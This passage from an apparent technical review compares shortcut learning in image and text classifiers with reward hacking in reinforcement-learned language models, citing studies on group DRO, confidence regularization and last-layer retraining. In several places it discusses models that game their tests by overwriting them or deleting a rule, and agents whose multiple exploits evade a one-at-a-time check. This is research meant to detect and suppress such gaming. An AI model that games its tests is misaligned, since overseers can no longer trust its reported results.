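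Removing a strategy can show how much an agent depends on it, even when the strategy is legitimate. In *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied agents for the card game Slay the Spire 2 after an official update weakened a card that one of them used heavily. That agent's win rate fell by 10 percentage points, and restoring that card alone recovered the whole loss. With further training under the new rules, the agent returned to its old level in three to five hours, using about 3% of the experience needed to learn from scratch.

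A later update changed 40 cards and lowered another agent's win rate by 34 points. After 300 million more decisions, it had regained only 10 points, no faster than when it first learned the character. Removing one favourite strategy may do little lasting harm, but an agent may have to relearn much of the game if its whole style of play depended on what was removed.

The agent that recovered quickly also stopped using the weakened card, even though it still worked in combination with other cards. When Wang and colleagues restored the original rule, the agent rejected the card all 156 times the game offered it. With more training, the agent began using the card again, but this took more than ten times as long as it had taken to stop. A penalty for hacking might similarly teach a model to avoid a useful tool that it had once misused, though Wang and colleagues did not test penalties.

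## What research on shortcuts in classifiers found

Before reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards existed, researchers asked whether a model that succeeds by the wrong means will learn the right ones once the wrong ones stop working. They studied classifiers, which learn from human-labelled examples to assign labels to images or text. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) described many failures of this kind as shortcut learning, where a shortcut is a rule that works on ordinary test data but fails when conditions change.

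A standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019). Its images show photographed birds on new backgrounds, and the classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In 95% of the 4,795 training images, waterbirds appear on water and landbirds on land. The other 240 images break this pattern, and 56 of them show a waterbird on land.

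Average accuracy is the share of new images the classifier gets right when the mix of birds and backgrounds is the same as in training. To find worst-group accuracy, researchers sort the test images into four groups by bird and background, score each group and take the lowest score. A classifier that looked only at the background would have an average accuracy of about 95% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Because the shortcut can raise average accuracy, that measure resembles a proxy reward, while worst-group accuracy is closer to genuine performance.

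The shortcut usually gives the right answer, unlike most hacks, and it does not depend on errors in the labels. The classifier is more like the CoinRun agent that ran to the right than like a model that rewrites its tests.

### Why an easy clue can block a harder one

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term gradient starvation for cases where a network learns the most frequent features first and then gets too little signal to learn the rest. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed the theory and illustrated it with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can learn to predict every move in the book from the arrows alone, and once it makes no errors, training gives it no signal to learn chess.

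The effect comes from the usual training loss, cross-entropy. For a choice between two labels, each example pushes on the network in proportion to the probability that the network still gives the wrong label:

push = 1 − p(right label)

An untrained network gives each label a probability of 0.5, so the push is 0.5. Once the arrow alone raises the right label's probability to 0.99, the push falls to 0.01. Every feature in the example shares that push, so learning the arrows makes the push to learn chess 50 times weaker. Pezeshki and colleagues say that one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. They prove that this happens in a simplified network with two overlapping features of unequal strength.

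A saturated reward has a similar effect in GRPO, where a correct solution provides no learning signal if every solution in its group earns full reward. In both cases, succeeding by a shortcut removes the signal for learning the harder method, though in a classifier the signal fades gradually.

*Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for any group with identical rewards, including groups in which every rollout fails. In one run with groups of four, 69% of the groups gave no signal. The paper's method gives every accepted rollout an advantage of 1 and every rejected one −1, regardless of the other rollouts in the group. It scored 45.4 points higher than a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean. It would not help against an exploit, though, because a hack and a correct solution would both receive 1.

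Pezeshki and colleagues propose penalising large outputs, so that the network cannot become very confident from one feature alone. They tested this on images of digits whose colour went with the label in training and mostly against it in testing. Test accuracy was 23.7% with ordinary training, 68.4% with the penalty, and 73.0% for a network trained on grey images. The penalised network had still learned the shortcut, since it scored 9.4% when shown colour without a digit, the same as the ordinary network. It did better on the full images because it had also learned the shapes. The result was similar in the arithmetic experiments where an exact verifier on some steps restored accuracy but the models kept writing the trigger word.

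This shows that a network can learn the intended feature without giving up the shortcut. However, a developer might not match the result, because Pezeshki and colleagues tuned every method on the test images. More recent theory supports the account of why networks learn shortcuts first. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, again for a simplified network, that the network learns the shortcut faster than the intended feature early in training if the shortcut is still stronger after a discount for the examples in which it misleads.

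### Giving the exceptions more weight

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, so the 56 waterbirds on land make up only about 1% of the total. Sagawa and colleagues used group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which concentrates on whichever group the network handles worst:

minimise: the largest of the four groups' average losses

Relying on the background then stops helping, because it produces a high loss on the exceptions. The table gives test accuracy on Waterbirds as percentages.

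| Settings | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.3 | 97.4 | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7 | 96.6 | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | 93.8 | 93.2 | 6.7 | 86.0 |

With standard settings, both methods classified all the training images correctly, including the exceptions. This left little loss in any group for group DRO to reduce. Group DRO still helped on Waterbirds, but on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces in which hair colour correlates with gender, both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group. The networks had fitted the exceptions in training without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

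A strong penalty on large weights, or early stopping, prevented the network from fitting the training examples this closely. Ordinary training then kept average accuracy high but did poorly on the exceptions. Group DRO prevented this trade-off because it minimises the loss on the worst-performing group. Changing the training objective therefore worked well only when the network could no longer satisfy it by memorising a few examples.

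Group DRO with early stopping averaged 0.6 points lower accuracy than ordinary training that also stopped early, and 4.1 points lower than ordinary training with standard settings. Average accuracy can fall even if the classifier recognises birds as well as before, because a classifier that ignores the background loses a clue that is useful in ordinary test images.

Group DRO also requires a background label for every training image. A probe that developers train on known hacks has the same limitation, because they must already have found the problem.

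### When suppression discards useful examples

On language tasks, suppressing shortcuts often lowered accuracy on ordinary data for another reason. In the MNLI dataset, the classifier must decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second. Pairs that share many words are usually implications, so counting shared words is a shortcut that works well on MNLI. A separate test, HANS, contains pairs on which it fails. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" shares nearly all its words with "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it.

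*Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) studied methods that first train a weak model on the shortcut alone, then reduce the influence of every example the weak model gets right. One method, product-of-experts, raised accuracy on HANS from 61.1% to 69.2% but lowered it on MNLI by 1.6 points. Another, applied to a different shortcut, lowered accuracy on MNLI from 84.3% to 80.5%. Utama and colleagues traced much of the loss from product-of-experts to the examples with reduced influence. These were correctly labelled and could have taught the model something besides the shortcut, so reducing their influence was like shrinking the training set.

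Their alternative, confidence regularization, keeps these examples but makes the training target less certain. A teacher model, trained in the ordinary way, gives each possible label a probability p. The weak model gives the right label a probability β, and the new target for each label is:

target = p^(1 − β) / (sum of p^(1 − β) over all labels)

Suppose the teacher gives the three labels 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. If β is 0, the target stays the same. If β is 0.8, because the shortcut nearly settles the answer, the target for the first label falls to 0.47 and the other two rise to 0.26 each. The model still learns which label is most likely, but training no longer pushes it toward high confidence. This method reached 69.1% accuracy on HANS and left accuracy on MNLI at 84.3%. Copying the teacher's unaltered probabilities alone raised HANS accuracy to 64.4%, so some of the gain did not come from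 targeting the shortcut.

The trade-off returned when nearly all the data supported the shortcut. In a set of paired questions from Quora, shared words alone gave the right answer for almost 80% of the training pairs. Confidence regularization lowered accuracy on true duplicates from 88.4% to 85.0%. On a harder test, it recognised only 19.8% of the non-duplicates that shared most of their words, up from 9.8%. Product-of-experts recognised 49.9% of them but lowered accuracy on true duplicates to 80.8%. When Utama and colleagues added 2,500 pairs designed to defeat the shortcut to the training data, confidence regularization scored 77.05% on the harder test, compared with 71.63% for ordinary training on the same data.

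Discarding hacks in reinforcement learning should harm task performance less than suppressing shortcuts does in classifiers, because most hacks contain no right answer to learn from. The exception is a rollout that overwrites the tests and also solves the problem. A monitor that removes these rollouts loses useful training signal, as product-of-experts did.

### When another shortcut remains

Most of these studies planted or targeted one shortcut. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The classifier must tell city cars from country cars. The background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the correct label in 95% of training images. The table gives average accuracy and how many points accuracy drops when one or both don't match.

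| Training | Average accuracy | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.6 | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO against background | 96.0 | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO against object | 95.7 | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO against both | 91.6 | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

Suppressing either shortcut more than doubled the accuracy drop caused by the other. Li and colleagues describe this as the model relying more on the remaining shortcut. Their method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate final layer on each kind of altered image, such as images with swapped backgrounds, and learns how much weight to give each layer for a new image. It handled both shortcuts, but it requires the developer to know what kinds of shortcut exist.

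A similar pattern appeared on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in which many pictures of cartons carry a watermark. Adding a watermark to every test image cut one standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. Training against reliance on texture made the watermark problem slightly worse. Adding a watermark had raised accuracy on cartons by 30 points, and after this training it raised it by 36. The test set has only 50 carton images, so that difference is three images, and UrbanCars is much better evidence.

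Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, offers a different explanation for these results. In a simplified linear model, each clue has a fixed strength, and the classifier is right when this total is above zero:

intended feature + helpful shortcuts − misleading shortcuts

Suppose the car itself has a strength of 1.5 and the two shortcuts, the background and the object, have a strength of 2 each. If only the background is misleading, the total is 1.5 + 2 − 2 = 1.5, and the classifier is right. After training removes the object's influence, the total is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the classifier is wrong. It relies on the background as much as before, but the object no longer offsets the background's effect. When both shortcuts are misleading, the same training raises the total from −2.5 to −0.5. Removing the background's influence as well makes the classifier right every time.

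The UrbanCars results fit this rule. Using group DRO to reduce reliance on the background raised accuracy from 28.4% to 39.5% when both the background and the object were misleading, but lowered it when only the object was. Alavi reproduced the pattern with bird photographs that had both a background and a watermark as shortcuts. Training on images with swapped backgrounds lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% when only the watermark was misleading, but raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%. Removing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

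Partial suppression can therefore look harmful on one test and helpful on another. The presence of several shortcuts can also make each one harder to detect. In an experiment with eight shortcuts, Alavi changed one at a time to see whether the network's answers changed. In three of five runs this check detected none of them, because the other seven outweighed the one that changed. An agent with several working exploits could pass a similar check, since disabling one might barely affect its score.

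Errors in suppressing one shortcut did more damage when another shortcut remained. Alavi simulated a faulty editing process that sometimes swapped in the wrong kind of bird but kept the old label. With the background suppressed and the watermark still in use, errors in 5% of the edited images cut worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. From those images, the network learned that the watermark was a more reliable guide to the label than the bird.

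A network without its known shortcuts may still not use the intended feature. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) warns that tests mostly confirm that a model avoids known shortcuts, and that removing those can lead it to use unknown ones. In reinforcement learning, one model that stopped replacing the test in the arithmetic game learned to delete a rule instead.

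### Retraining only the last layer

A low worst-group score might mean that the network never learned to recognise the bird, or that it can recognise the bird but relies on the background instead. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes a way to tell these cases apart. The earlier layers of a network turn an image into a list of features, and the last layer weighs them to choose a label. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way, froze every layer but the last, and trained a new last layer on a small set of examples in which all groups were equally common. The new layer could use information about the bird only if the frozen layers already contained it.

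| Task | Shortcut | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | Groups mentioned | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

On Waterbirds, the new last layer did slightly better than group DRO, which trains the whole network and scored 91.4%. The ordinary network had therefore learned the intended feature but given it too little weight. A simpler test by Kirichenko and colleagues supports this. They trained a network only on images in which the background matched the bird. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on the usual test images but 94% when the birds appeared on plain grey, close to the 95.5% scored by a network trained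 only on grey backgrounds.

These networks had already trained on ImageNet, so much of their ability to recognise birds may have come from that training. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy digit in the top half and a harder picture in the bottom half. When the digit always agreed with the label, worst-group accuracy was zero. Training a new last layer still let the network recognise the harder picture when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a photograph of a car or truck. If the digit disagreed with the label in a few of the original training images, a new last layer worked even for the photographs.

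In Alavi's experiments, retraining only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet raised its worst-group accuracy on bird photographs from 66.5% to 95.7%, close to the 98.2% from retraining every layer. The same method raised the worst-group accuracy of a network trained from scratch to tell cats from dogs, with four shortcuts available, from 0% to only 19.0%, compared with 71.3% for full retraining. The bird network already had a skill that it wasn't using, while the other network had mostly never learned one. The tasks also differed in difficulty and number of shortcuts, so earlier training may not explain the whole contrast.

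Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, revised the explanation for these gains. Some studies had reported improvements even when the data for the new layer was as unbalanced as the original training set. Hill and colleagues varied the balance directly and found significant gains only when the new data was better balanced, so retraining the last layer still requires a source of exceptions. But a new last layer reached about the same worst-group accuracy as a whole network trained on equally balanced data, which supports the original finding that the frozen layers already held most of what the task required.

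Training a new last layer can also underestimate what a network has learned. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured how much a network's output depended on the intended half of an image and how much on the shortcut half. The intended half accounted for 69.9% of the effect after ordinary training and 81.6% with a new last layer. Many image networks average each feature over the whole picture before the last layer, which mixes the two halves. When Chew and Wang replaced that averaging step with one that could select parts of the image, the intended half's share rose to 95.2%, about the same as in a network trained without the shortcut.

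For reward hacking, this supports using brief training on clean tasks to test whether a model has lost a skill. If the skill doesn't return, the result is hard to interpret, because a larger change to the model might have recovered it, as it did for Chew and Wang. Skills that a language model had before reinforcement learning are more likely to survive unused, but a skill it would have first learned during clean training may never have formed.

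Wu and Tang found a little evidence that hacking can leave a model's internals largely unchanged. They located three concepts in the activations of a starting model, a clean-trained model and a hack-trained model. In both trained models, the direction for each concept had a similarity of at least 0.99 to its direction in the starting model, where 1 means the same direction. But a model could keep these general concepts and still become worse at programming.

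### A classifier cannot change its training data

The comparison with reinforcement learning does not fully hold, because a policy generates its own training examples. The 56 images of waterbirds on land stay in a classifier's training set with the right labels, however much the classifier relies on the background. Once a policy starts to hack, its correct solutions can disappear from the data.

If a model would solve a task in 10% of honest attempts but hacks in 90% of rollouts, only 1% of its rollouts are correct, and a group of eight contains a correct solution about 8% of the time. Group DRO can give more weight to a rare image, but no weighting can reinforce a solution the model did not produce. Early suppression therefore matters more for a policy than for a classifier.

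Suppression can also help a policy in a way it cannot help a classifier. If the model in this example returns to honest attempts, the share of groups with a correct solution rises from 8% to 57% without any new tasks. Utama and colleagues had to add new sentence pairs to get more examples that contradicted the shortcut.

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) used GRPO to train one model in a clean environment and another in an environment with a loophole, stopping the second when its reward overtook the first's. It concludes that the second model learned only to exploit the loophole and lost its reasoning ability. A gap between two such models could also arise because the hacking model stopped generating the solutions that the clean one learned from. A classifier learns the right answer to every exception from its label, even if it has never given that answer, while a policy has to find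 the answer before training can reinforce it.
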